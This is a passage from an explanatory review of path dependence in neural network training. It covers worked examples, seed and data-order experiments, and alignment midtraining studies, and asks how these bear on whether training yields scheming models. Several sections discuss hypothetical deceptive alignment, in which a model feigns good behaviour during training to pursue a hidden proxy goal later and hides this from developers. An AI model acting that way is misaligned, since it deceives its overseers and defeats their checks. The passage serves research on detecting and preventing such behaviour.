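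Belrose and Pope do offer more specific evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. Scheming also seems to require chains of reasoning, which may be hard for networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. Carlsmith considers this kind of evidence more useful than the argument over indifference. He also thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires matters more than the simplicity of a schemer's goal. But neither tendency rules scheming out. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning over many passes, and useful models already respond very differently to small changes in wording, such as the addition of "not".

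The dispute was still going in May 2026, when the post *counting arguments in ai safety* compared the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. Counting possible goals likewise gives an answer only once someone has chosen how to sample them.

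A commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any way of sampling, unless very specific information was built in to favour them. For example, of all the possible parameter settings of an enormous network that would produce a superintelligent system, very few would produce a friendly one. The post's author compared this to counting all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Very few of those animals would have legs, but evolution produces legs readily. Developers do put specific information into training, through the data and the rewards, and the count does not show how hard it is for that information to select a friendly model. The author still allowed that counting provides some evidence, which becomes weaker the less the count resembles how developers actually train a system.

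## How the order of learning can decide the result

Training builds a network gradually, and what the network has learnt at one point can affect what it learns next. Path dependence is how much a trained model's behaviour depends on the details and order of its training. If path dependence is high, comparing finished models by their simplicity or number, as in the dispute over counting, will not show which one training produces. Researchers would have to work out which features a network learns first and how those features affect what it learns later.

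### Two kinds of consistency

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* proposes two measures of path dependence. Consistency over time is how well a model's properties partway through training predict its final properties. Consistency between runs is how well the result of one training run predicts the result of another with slightly different settings.

Suppose half of CoinRun training runs produced an agent that seeks the coin and half produced one that runs right. Consistency between runs would be poor, but consistency over time would be good if a developer could pause a run early and tell which agent it would produce. Hebbar and Hubinger treat this combination as typical of high path dependence. When path dependence is low, they expect every run to end with the same kind of agent, even if the half-trained network looked quite different.

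The similarity between training runs and the persistence of what a model learns early may not move in opposite directions. Hubinger accepts in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that both could be high, as they would be if every run learnt the same thing early and kept it. Both could also be low, if networks kept reorganising and still ended up in different places. In that case, developers would learn little from inspecting a model early or repeating its training.

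Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, objects to grouping so many properties under one name without evidence that they go together. He separates three questions: whether different random starting parameters would change the result, whether a slightly different training process would change it, and whether training would produce something else if it could jump straight to a finished network instead of building one step by step. For the last question, he compares training with evolution, which also builds things step by step and has apparently had difficulty producing wheels.

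Whether training runs produce different models is a separate question from whether the order of learning matters. If gradient descent behaves like random sampling from the networks that fit the data, as Mingard and colleagues' results suggest, two runs can produce different models because they are different draws, and the order in which training built each model would not matter. Every run might also produce the same model because each had to build it in the same order.

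### A worked example with two features

The order of training examples can matter because gradient descent calculates each update from the network's current parameters, so one batch changes the effect of the next. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, points out that training on batch A and then batch B generally leads to different parameters from training on B and then A. Different parameters can still compute the same function, so this does not show that order affects the model's behaviour.

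An invented example shows when it does. A model has to answer yes ($y=1$) or no ($y=-1$) using two features, A and B. In every training example, A has the value $4y$ and B has the value $y$, so either feature alone gives the right answer. The model multiplies A by a weight $a$ and B by a weight $b$, and answers yes if the sum is positive. Its margin, which measures how firmly it gives the right answer, is $m=4a+b$. With the standard logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and infinitely small training steps, the weights change at the rates

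$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{4}{1+e^{m}},\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

If both weights start at zero, $a$ is always four times $b$. Feature A then supplies $16/17$ of the margin, or about 94%. On a new input where the features conflict, the model follows A.

Now suppose the model first trains on examples that contain only B, until $b$ reaches 5. This takes $5+e^5-1\approx152$ units of time. The developers then add A and train on both features. The model already gives the right answers with over 99% confidence, so the gradient of the loss is small, and $a$ starts to grow about 75 times more slowly than it would have from zero. A takes over when its contribution to the margin, $4a$, exceeds B's, $b$, which takes about 2,500 more units of time.

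| Time spent training on both features | A's contribution | B's contribution | Feature the model follows in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | B |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5.1 | B |
| 500 | 3.8 | 5.2 | B |
| 2,515 | 5.3 | 5.3 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 5.4 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 11.0 | 5.7 | A |

The order of training decides the result if the developers stop before 2,515 units, but has no lasting effect if they continue for long enough. Testing the model on more examples of the same kind would not show them which had happened, because it answers all of them correctly throughout.

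A longer head start takes much longer to undo. If the first stage continued until $b$ reached 10, A would need about 108 million units to take over, around 43,000 times as long.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the effect of the order must eventually disappear in problems like this one. The balance between the weights approaches the one that gives the largest margin for weights of a given overall size, which here is four parts $a$ to one part $b$. But with a fixed step size, the remaining error in this balance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, a rate that Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, call "extremely slow". In the example, A's share of the margin would take more than $10^{48}$ units to reach 90%.

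A small amount of weight decay, a common technique that continually shrinks every weight, can make this happen much sooner. If developers shrank the weights by 1% per unit of time while training on both features, A would take over after about 63 units instead of 2,515. So even in this tiny model, whether order matters in practice depends on the length of training and on the amount of weight decay, which developers may have chosen for other reasons.

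### Why early learning can persist

The slow growth of A is an example of gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the error signal that the network would have used to learn another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats. The network learnt to classify the animals by brightness alone, although their shapes and fur were still visible.

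*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses the effect mathematically and demonstrates it with points on a plane. In one arrangement, the network needed both the horizontal and the vertical position to separate two classes. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network learnt to use only the horizontal position, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, changes to the architecture and several standard methods, including weight decay, did not make it use both positions.

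The paper's main theorem shows that, in a simplified network with two features whose learning is linked, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. This alone does not make the order of training important, because the simplified problem has a single best solution that training would reach from any starting point. Starvation creates path dependence when the order of the data gives a head start to a feature that would otherwise have been starved, as it did for B.

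Path dependence can be permanent if a network has several stable solutions. For example, a single parameter $w$ with loss $(w^2-1)^2$ has zero loss at both $w=1$ and $w=-1$. Training moves the parameter to 1 if it starts just above zero and to −1 if it starts just below. If a developer moves it from 1 to 0.5, further training returns it to 1, but if they move it to −0.5, training takes it to −1, where it stays. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that whole ways of representing the world might be stable solutions like these. Some networks might store the colour of apples in one kind of component and other networks in a different kind, with no stable mixture of the two. An intervention during training would then either fade almost completely or permanently change the final model.

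Some abilities may also need several parts that are useless until the network has all of them. Suppose an ability depends on the product of three parameters, $w_1w_2w_3$, and each starts at 0.01. The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the product of the other two, which is only 0.0001, so training barely changes any of them at first. If an earlier task had already raised two of them to 1, the gradient for the third would be 10,000 times larger. Without an earlier task that makes the parts useful, training may never find a solution that would fit the data well.

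### Why early learning can disappear

Later training can also replace what a network learnt first. In grokking, for instance, a network that has memorised its training examples eventually switches to a general rule. Hebbar and Hubinger worry about a larger version of this, in which general reasoning machinery develops late and displaces many specialised circuits (parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation) because it handles more cases with fewer parameters.

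*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes such a replacement in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The networks quickly learnt to use the examples in their input, but a slower-developing strategy later took over, much as A overtakes B. The training data favoured the slower strategy in the long run. When the researchers changed the data to remove this advantage, the early strategy persisted. Its survival therefore depended on the data as well as on its head start.

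Another argument against path dependence is that networks have so many parameters that there is usually a path from one solution to another. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) cites work by Draxler and colleagues and by Garipov and colleagues, who found that paths of low loss often connect solutions that seem separate. If training is biased towards one solution, it may be able to reach that solution without passing through a region of high loss.

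But training won't necessarily follow a path just because one exists. If the loss is equally low all the way along, ordinary gradients don't push training in either direction. Even a gentle downward slope can take too long to follow, as the 2,515 units in the example show. Carlsmith adds that evolution presumably also searches a space with very many dimensions, yet the fact that it must proceed step by step still seems to matter.

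Early learning may not matter if the task permits only one good way of representing the world. Every network would then have to learn that representation, whatever it learnt first. This could be true of some concepts and not others. For example, a network may need to represent solid objects to make accurate predictions, but may not need to answer questions honestly.

### Checks made midway through training

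Path dependence affects how much developers can learn about the unlabelled domain while a model is still simple enough to check. If path dependence is high, the result of the honesty check in the question-answering example probably still holds after the model becomes too complex to check. If it is low, the model may reorganise after that point. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a case where two kinds of model look stable and distinct for most of training, until a late component removes the difference between them, along with any safety property that depended on it.

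High path dependence would also let developers choose between runs. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all runs produce an honest reporter and that 95% of the models that are honest at the check stay honest. A developer who trained ten models and kept one that passed would raise the chance of honesty from 50% to 95%. If every run produced much the same model, training ten would give the developer no real choice, but whatever researchers learnt about one finished model would apply to the others.

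The 95% is the difficult part, because researchers would have to check the models again at the end to measure it, and they cannot do that. They could extrapolate from how well other properties persist, or from how well honesty persists between two earlier points, but that would be an inference from the labelled domain to the unlabelled one, with the same weakness as the other extrapolations.

Even if an honest reporter persists as training continues, that also may not be enough. When it is checked, it translates the concepts the model has at that point. As the model becomes more capable, it may acquire concepts that this translation does not cover, and training on human judgements could teach it to answer questions about those by simulating the evaluator. The original translation would then handle a shrinking share of the questions.

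If early checks are valid, developers would also like to correct the problems they find. Early correction is more promising when path dependence is high, but it has to affect the structure that later training builds on. Hebbar and Hubinger warn that training on difficult examples midway through training might add only a shallow patch, which later training erases.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how the timing of safety material in pre-training affects a language model's safety. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on safe text only until they added the safety material, which included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals, and markers on harmful passages. They added it from the start, after 20% of pre-training, after 60%, or not at all. With ordinary text generation,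 the models were safest straight after pre-training if the material began at 20% or 60%. When the researchers used the markers to steer the models away from harmful text, adding the material from the start worked best.

Models that started later also received less safety material overall, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. But more material did not always make models safer, because the models that received it from the start did not do best in both tests.

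### Different laboratories and pure priors

High path dependence also has drawbacks. If small differences in training change how a model generalises, a laboratory copying another's safe procedure might have to copy it very precisely. Hebbar and Hubinger think alignment is probably more sensitive to such differences than capability. If so, a laboratory could reproduce a model's abilities but not its honesty, and see nothing wrong in its test scores. If alignment and capability were closely linked, a mistake in the procedure would also damage the model's abilities, and the laboratory would be more likely to notice.

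With low path dependence, laboratories using similar methods would get similar results. This would help if the usual result were good, but if it were bad, every laboratory would have the same problem and small adjustments would not fix it.

High path dependence would also make it hard to build a training process that follows a pure prior, such as a preference for the smallest circuit. The smaller of two circuits might need parts that training never builds, or a feature that the network learns faster might remove the gradient that would have formed it. Developers would need low path dependence to get honesty from a carefully chosen prior, but high path dependence to preserve honesty they have already checked.

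### Hubinger's paths to three kinds of model

Hubinger's simplicity comparison between internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned models ignored the path that training takes. In the other half of *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he assumes that the path matters and asks which of the three kinds of model is easiest for training to reach. Gradient descent tends to make the changes that improve performance fastest, so he looks for short paths on which every step brings a clear gain. He again assumes that a model must fully understand the developers' intentions to get a perfect score.

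All three paths start with a model that has learnt rough proxies, such as "go right" or an imperfect way of detecting gold coins. Training improves these proxies and the model's picture of the world together, because improving only one brings diminishing returns. Eventually that picture includes the fact that the model is in training and what the training rewards.

To become internally aligned, the model has to acquire perfect proxies before it understands its training. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely when the goal is complex. A rough proxy is easy to find and often good enough, so most of the early improvement comes from learning about the world. He also notes that developers use far more computation for pre-training, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than for fine-tuning.

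If understanding comes first, the model's knowledge of the world describes the intended goal better than its proxies do. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang. Training can close it by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the better description, because acting on that description will improve the model's score. The model is then corrigibly aligned. But an early pointer is likely to be slightly wrong, and the model will follow it even where it knows that the developers want something else. Training then has to correct the pointer in many small steps.

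Training can also close the gap by making the model pursue a proxy, such as gold coins, for ever instead of only in the current task. The model is then deceptively aligned. Because it can already plan, this one change lets it use everything it knows about the developers' intentions at once. Hubinger therefore thinks that this path is the shortest and that deceptive alignment is the most likely result.

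He expects each of the three kinds of model to be stable once training reaches it, because no further change would improve the score. A deceptive model would therefore keep whatever proxy goal it happened to have, since a model with the goal of getting stamps would behave as well in training as one with the goal of getting coins. The order of learning would have decided both that the model is deceptive and which goal it has.

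In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton also treats the order as crucial but thinks the dangerous orders are unlikely. He argues that pre-training is very unlikely to produce long-term goals or an awareness of being in training. He also considers deceptive alignment very unlikely if a model understands the intended goal before it pursues goals to any great extent. Hubinger and Wheaton can therefore agree that understanding comes early. The result depends on whether the model is already pursuing a proxy by then. Training might extend an existing proxy, but if the model has none, the first goal it acquires could be the intended one.

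Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent can make the deceptive change in small steps that each improve the score. A slightly stronger concern for the future may bring no benefit until it is strong enough to make the model try to score well for the sake of its later goals. He also doubts that the goal would stay fixed afterwards. If the score no longer depends on the model's final goal, other pressures in training can change that goal without lowering the score. And before the model understands its training, any goal that leads it to give up reward now for something later will lower its score, so training will work against that goal.

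Even so, Carlsmith thinks that the path probably matters and that scheming is more likely if it does. He expects a schemer's extra reasoning to count against it in a direct comparison of finished models, so he thinks a schemer would most likely arise from training that reaches a scheming goal early and gets stuck there. He estimated the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human model that is trained with standard methods, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. This is far below Hubinger's estimates and far above Belrose and Pope's.

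If the path matters, Hubinger thinks developers could intervene before deception develops. They could inspect the early proxies and try to improve them while the model has no reason to hide anything. Waiting until the model deceives would be much worse, because training it on the cases they catch might only make it more cautious, which is a smaller change than replacing its goal.

### When runs agree but a nudge changes the result

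Path dependence can be high even if a model behaves the same way after a thousand training runs with different random seeds. In the example with two features, practically every ordinary run that starts from small random weights ends up following A. Yet 152 units of training on B alone are enough to make the model follow B for a long time afterwards. Random variation almost never produces such a head start, but a developer can easily produce it on purpose.

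Whether this counts as path dependence is partly a matter of definition. The path hardly matters for predicting what the usual process will produce, but it matters a great deal for a developer who can choose the order of the data, or for someone who accidentally introduces an unusual first stage.

Agreement between runs is also hard to establish. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argued that there was no conclusive evidence of low path dependence for any existing training process, because showing it would require showing that two models are equivalent on essentially all inputs. Researchers can compare two models' answers in the unlabelled domain without knowing which are right, but only on the inputs they think to try, and the important differences might appear in a rare situation.

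Mutlu's experiment shows that two networks can have nearly the same accuracy and still behave differently. He trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. One network in each pair learnt the digits 0 to 4 first and then 5 to 9, and the other learnt them in the reverse order. Both then had identical training on all ten digits. In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they gave different answers to about 3% of the images. Since each was wrong on only about 1.5%, they seem to have made mostly different mistakes. In a further test with five pairs, the networks still disagreed and still differed internally after 50,000 updates of identical training. However, Mutlu used no weight decay, and in the example with two features even a little weight decay removed the effect of order much sooner.

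### Whether the answer depends on the training process

The same commenter doubted that one answer would hold for all of machine learning, and suggested treating path dependence as a choice developers make when designing a training process. Hebbar and Hubinger also expect the answer to vary with the task and the network, though they suspect a general factor underlies the different kinds of path dependence.

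Recent experiments on midtraining, an extra stage between pre-training and final training, support the view that what a language model learns earlier can change the result of later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then applied ordinary alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their documents had discussed different specifications. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and that later training weakened such effects without removing them.

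The differences persisted less in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers trained one model on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, a second on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the first two mostly behaved alike, and on tasks where the models had to act, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

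These results need not conflict. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning was about how to behave, so the earlier documents could affect what the models learnt from it. OpenAI's reinforcement learning taught skills with checkable answers and included no safety training, so the documents may have had less to influence. OpenAI also says that it used only one kind of document, that it may have used too few documents, and that adding them earlier might have worked better. The models in these studies read different documents, so the studies test whether early training has a lasting effect, but not whether the order of the same material matters.

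Reinforcement learning can add path dependence of its own, because the model's behaviour determines what it learns from next. In supervised training, the developers choose the examples, and a model that relies on B still sees A every time. But if early reinforcement learning leaves a model choosing the better of two actions only once in a thousand attempts, the model will rarely get the chance to learn that the action is better. The effect can be irreversible, as when Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent cut down every tree and had none left to learn from.

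## Experiments on path dependence

Researchers measure consistency between runs by repeating training with a different random seed and comparing the finished models. They measure consistency over time by tracking what a network learns early, or deliberately changing it, and checking what remains at the end of training. Most of these experiments had nothing to do with alignment, but several test how models behave on examples unlike those they were trained on.

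### Fine-tuning with different seeds

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained parameters and differed only in the random starting values of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

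On new examples like those in training, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A model can do well on the training task this way, but it would wrongly conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

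A developer who looked only at accuracy on familiar examples would not have noticed this difference. However, the copies performed fairly consistently on five of the test's six main categories. Even the best copy got a third of the swapped sentences wrong, so the seeds seem to have affected how heavily a copy relied on the shortcut, but no seed got rid of it.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used the same models to find out whether the copies that relied on the shortcut had settled in a different region of parameter space. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parameters of two copies, a mixture of them is

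$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B.$$

The researchers moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured each mixture's loss on familiar examples. The loss tended to stay low when both copies relied on the shortcut or both handled word order better. When they mixed one copy of each kind, the loss rose at intermediate values of $\alpha$. The two groups were in separate basins, which are regions of low loss, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them.

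This comparison uses only familiar, labelled examples, so it could show that two models have learnt different strategies even if nobody can label the cases where the strategies disagree. It would not show which strategy is the intended one, so Juneja and colleagues also needed the test with swapped sentences.

They also followed models learning to recognise duplicate questions. As training went on, some models near the edge of the shortcut basin moved towards the other basin, while those near the centre of the shortcut basin became more firmly settled there. An early check could therefore predict the final strategy of many models, although different seeds led to different strategies, as Hebbar and Hubinger expect when path dependence is high. A curved path of low loss may connect the basins, but ordinary fine-tuning did not follow one.

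### Whether the order itself matters

A random seed usually controls both the model's starting values and the order of the data. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) varied the two separately. They combined 25 sets of starting values with 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and 15 with 15 on a larger dataset, for a total of 2,100 training runs. Only the starting values of the final layer varied, and that layer held 0.0006% of the model's parameters.

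On a task of recognising paraphrases, varying either the starting values or the order of the training data alone produced nearly as much variation in scores as varying both. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.061 across all runs, 0.058 when only the order varied, and 0.059 when only the starting values varied.

The same thing happens when researchers train language models from scratch. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the training data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and added up, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Almost any small disturbance seems to be enough to change the result of training.

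Shuffling the data is therefore a weak test of whether a deliberately chosen order would change what a model learns. A new shuffle may only produce another draw from the same set of possible models, much as random sampling does in Mingard and colleagues' comparison. Dodge and colleagues did find that some orders and some starting values were consistently better than others on a given dataset. But they scored the models on familiar examples and did not test whether the better runs also generalised better to unfamiliar ones.

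### Pre-training with different seeds

All the BERT copies shared one pre-training run. Repeating pre-training is much more expensive, so the experiments that do it mostly use small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 pre-training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a given size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. The only two outliers were runs of the largest size whose loss spiked suddenly.

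The individual answers were less alike. The researchers measured agreement between two models with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the models give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end, at step 143,000. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably between guesses, since such small models get many questions wrong.

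Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different random seeds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. If the trend continues, very large models may predict ordinary text in much the same way whatever their seed. But predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones, and situations that nobody can label are likely to be even rarer.

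*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) examines how differences from pre-training affect later generalisation. Yang and Park pre-trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as an arbitrary code, so the models had to learn the map from these statements. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalisation test used examples that mixed cities from the two groups.

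The models' final pre-training losses were all within 5% of one another, and the median model was right 89% of the time on new examples of the familiar kind. On the mixed examples, the models' best accuracies during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%.

| Accuracy on mixed groups | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 40% or more | 3 |
| 30% to 40% | 12 |
| 20.5% to 30% | 47 |
| Below 20.5%, no better than the researchers' baseline for failure | 216 |

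Choosing the models with the lowest pre-training loss would hardly have helped, since only two of the 27 best by that measure reached 30%. Yang and Park also crossed the starting parameters and data orders of ten runs, and found that a good run depended on the particular combination and that neither factor predicted the result on its own.

The researchers traced the difference to how each model represented the cities. When they trained two poor models to imitate the outputs of a good one, the poor models' answers matched the good model's more often, but they still scored 7% on mixed groups. Training the same two models to imitate the good model's internal activity instead raised their scores to 28% and 27%. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers before fine-tuning and still learn different things from it.

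Yang and Park found a similar pattern in public language models. After fine-tuning on invented facts about people, cities and countries, the ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model correctly answered between 30% and 54% of questions that required combining two facts. In a 160-million-parameter version, copying a stronger model's internal activity raised the score from 22% to 40%. A control that only kept the model's own activity in place reached 26%.

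### Early structures that persist

In another experiment, Yang and Park pre-trained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and the models formed two separate maps. The researchers then supplied the missing relations by fine-tuning the models on all seven original tasks with groups that mixed cities from both regions. None of the 25 fine-tuning runs reached 20.5% on the mixed angle test, whereas 62 of the 278 ordinary models did. Copying in the internal activity of a model with a single map did improve the score, so the network was able to hold a joint map that fine-tuning had not built.

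The kind of data an image classifier sees early in training can have a lasting effect. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained classifiers on blurred pictures, then switched to sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never recovered, and its final error could be three times as high as normal. A short period of blur did the most harm around the thirtieth pass and little or none later.

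Turning the pictures upside down or permuting the labels early in training did no lasting damage to the network's performance. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them. The researchers suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures learns to ignore fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures. If language models are similar, later training may easily change which answers a model attaches to its concepts but have difficulty changing the concepts themselves.

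Weight decay shortened B's advantage in the example with two features, but it did not remove this effect. Stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp. The damage was worse in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) also reports critical periods in much simpler networks, and links them to depth, the structure of the data and competition between sources of information.

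Early training can also make a network less able to learn from later data. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models that learnt to predict Python code from scratch with models that had first learnt from ordinary text. Pre-training on text helped greatly when there was little code to learn from. In one case, a pre-trained model with 40 million parameters did as well as it would have from scratch with about 1,000 times as much code. But the smallest models did better without pre-training when they had plenty of code. This was true even when they had 10 or 100 times the amount of code that would normally be nearly enough. The paper calls this effect "ossification".

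They had not tuned the fine-tuning settings and thought that better ones might let the models recover. They also warned that large models might behave differently. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found a related problem in several existing models, where longer pre-training sometimes made the fine-tuned model worse. Both studies measure performance after fine-tuning, so they show that early training can interfere with later learning, but not that a particular goal or concept would survive.

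### Early structures that disappear, and structures that always form

In grokking, the early solution does not last. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of mathematical operations with some entries missing. The networks fitted the training entries while doing no better than chance on the missing ones. In some cases, their accuracy on the missing entries rose to 100% much later in training. Someone who inspected such a network soon after it had fitted the training data would have misjudged its final performance.

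*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) showed that grokking depends on choices developers can make. The paper attributes grokking to the overall size of the network's weights. A network can fit the training data with weights of many sizes, but it performs well on new data only within a narrower range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training examples first and generalise only after its weights have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this account to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to remove it from mathematical tasks where it normally occurs. Developers may similarly be able to adjust how persistent early learning is, at least in small networks.

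Other structures seem to form in every run. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will follow again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a short period early in training when these heads appear and the model becomes much better at using its context. The period did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it looked the same when the researchers trained some small models on a different dataset.

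In van der Wal and colleagues' runs, models of all sizes began to give non-random answers after roughly 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about when earlier work had found induction heads forming. This is good evidence of low path dependence for a basic and very useful ability. Induction heads detect repetition, which helps a model predict nearly any text, so training strongly favours learning this ability in every run. There is no comparable pressure towards the same answer in every run on questions that training never scores.

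A network can also retain information about the order of its training data that its ordinary answers do not reveal. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on one set of made-up names and then on another. After further training to identify the stage each name came from, the model was right 79.8% of the time on names left out of that further training, compared with 50% by guessing. The paper does not claim that models use this information in normal operation.

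### Early interventions and later training

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) tests the effect of data order directly by comparing a pre-training schedule in which the share of misaligned data grew over time with one in which it shrank. At the end of pre-training, the model that received most of its misaligned data early was better behaved, as one would expect if recent data count most. Fine-tuning reversed this ranking. The model with early misaligned data now gave misaligned text about as much probability as a model trained on a high share of misaligned data throughout. The model with late misaligned data did about as well as one trained on a low share throughout.

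This is strong evidence that order can matter, because someone testing the models before fine-tuning would have picked the wrong one. But in the text the models generated, fine-tuning suppressed misaligned output in every case, with negligible differences between schedules. A difference in probabilities could still matter if unusual prompts or further training made it show in the output.

*Alignment Pretraining* also measured how much of the benefit from documents about well-behaved AI systems survives later training. The researchers gave several models with 6.9 billion parameters identical fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The benefit also extended to questions that the researchers had not used to create the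 documents.

However, the documents also helped when they were introduced late. Without that prompt, the fine-tuned model that had trained on them throughout pre-training chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time. A model that trained on about a tenth as much of this material, all in the last 1% of training, did so 15.2% of the time. With only one run of each kind, the difference of two percentage points could easily be due to the seed. The benefit survived fine-tuning, but the experiment gives little reason to think it survived because the model learned good behaviour first.

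Documents about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, however, the model trained on them throughout pre-training made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. One possible reason is that it had learnt to represent bad behaviour more clearly, which made that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to remove. This result is evidence against a general rule that early exposure to bad material does lasting harm.

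Sam and colleagues found that timing also affected how safe the models remained after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary text generation, the models stayed safest if safety material was introduced after about 20% of pre-training. The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from learning general, safe material first. The unequal amounts of safety material complicate this result too.

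Late pre-training data can affect a model in ways that behavioural tests do not reveal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that were equally good at following instructions, refusing harmful requests and performing tasks after their first fine-tuning. Given the same further training, they diverged because of differences in their late pre-training data. Yang and Park likewise found different capacities to learn behind similar outputs.

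Other studies of alignment midtraining have had mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes three of them. In one, the benefits of training on documents about an AI's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. Another found weaker effects when models had to resist pressure after fine-tuning, and the third found that the results depended on the training settings and on cues in the context. OpenAI's results were similarly uneven, with most differences disappearing in realistic conversations and tasks.

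### How fine-tuning differs from pre-training

McCoy and colleagues got very different models by changing only the fine-tuning seed. In Yang and Park's experiment, the pre-training seed mattered much more. When they fine-tuned seven of their models with 14 seeds each, only the models near the boundary between good and bad generalisation changed much from one seed to another. BERT may have been a borderline case for word order, with representations that supported both the shortcut and a better generalisation. On this interpretation, pre-training determines which generalisations are easy for a model to learn, and the randomness of fine-tuning matters when more than one is easy to learn.

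Pre-training also seems to fix behaviour more firmly than fine-tuning does. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that further fine-tuning quickly erases earlier fine-tuned behaviour, while behaviour from pre-training is far more robust. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' quick reversal of emergent misalignment.

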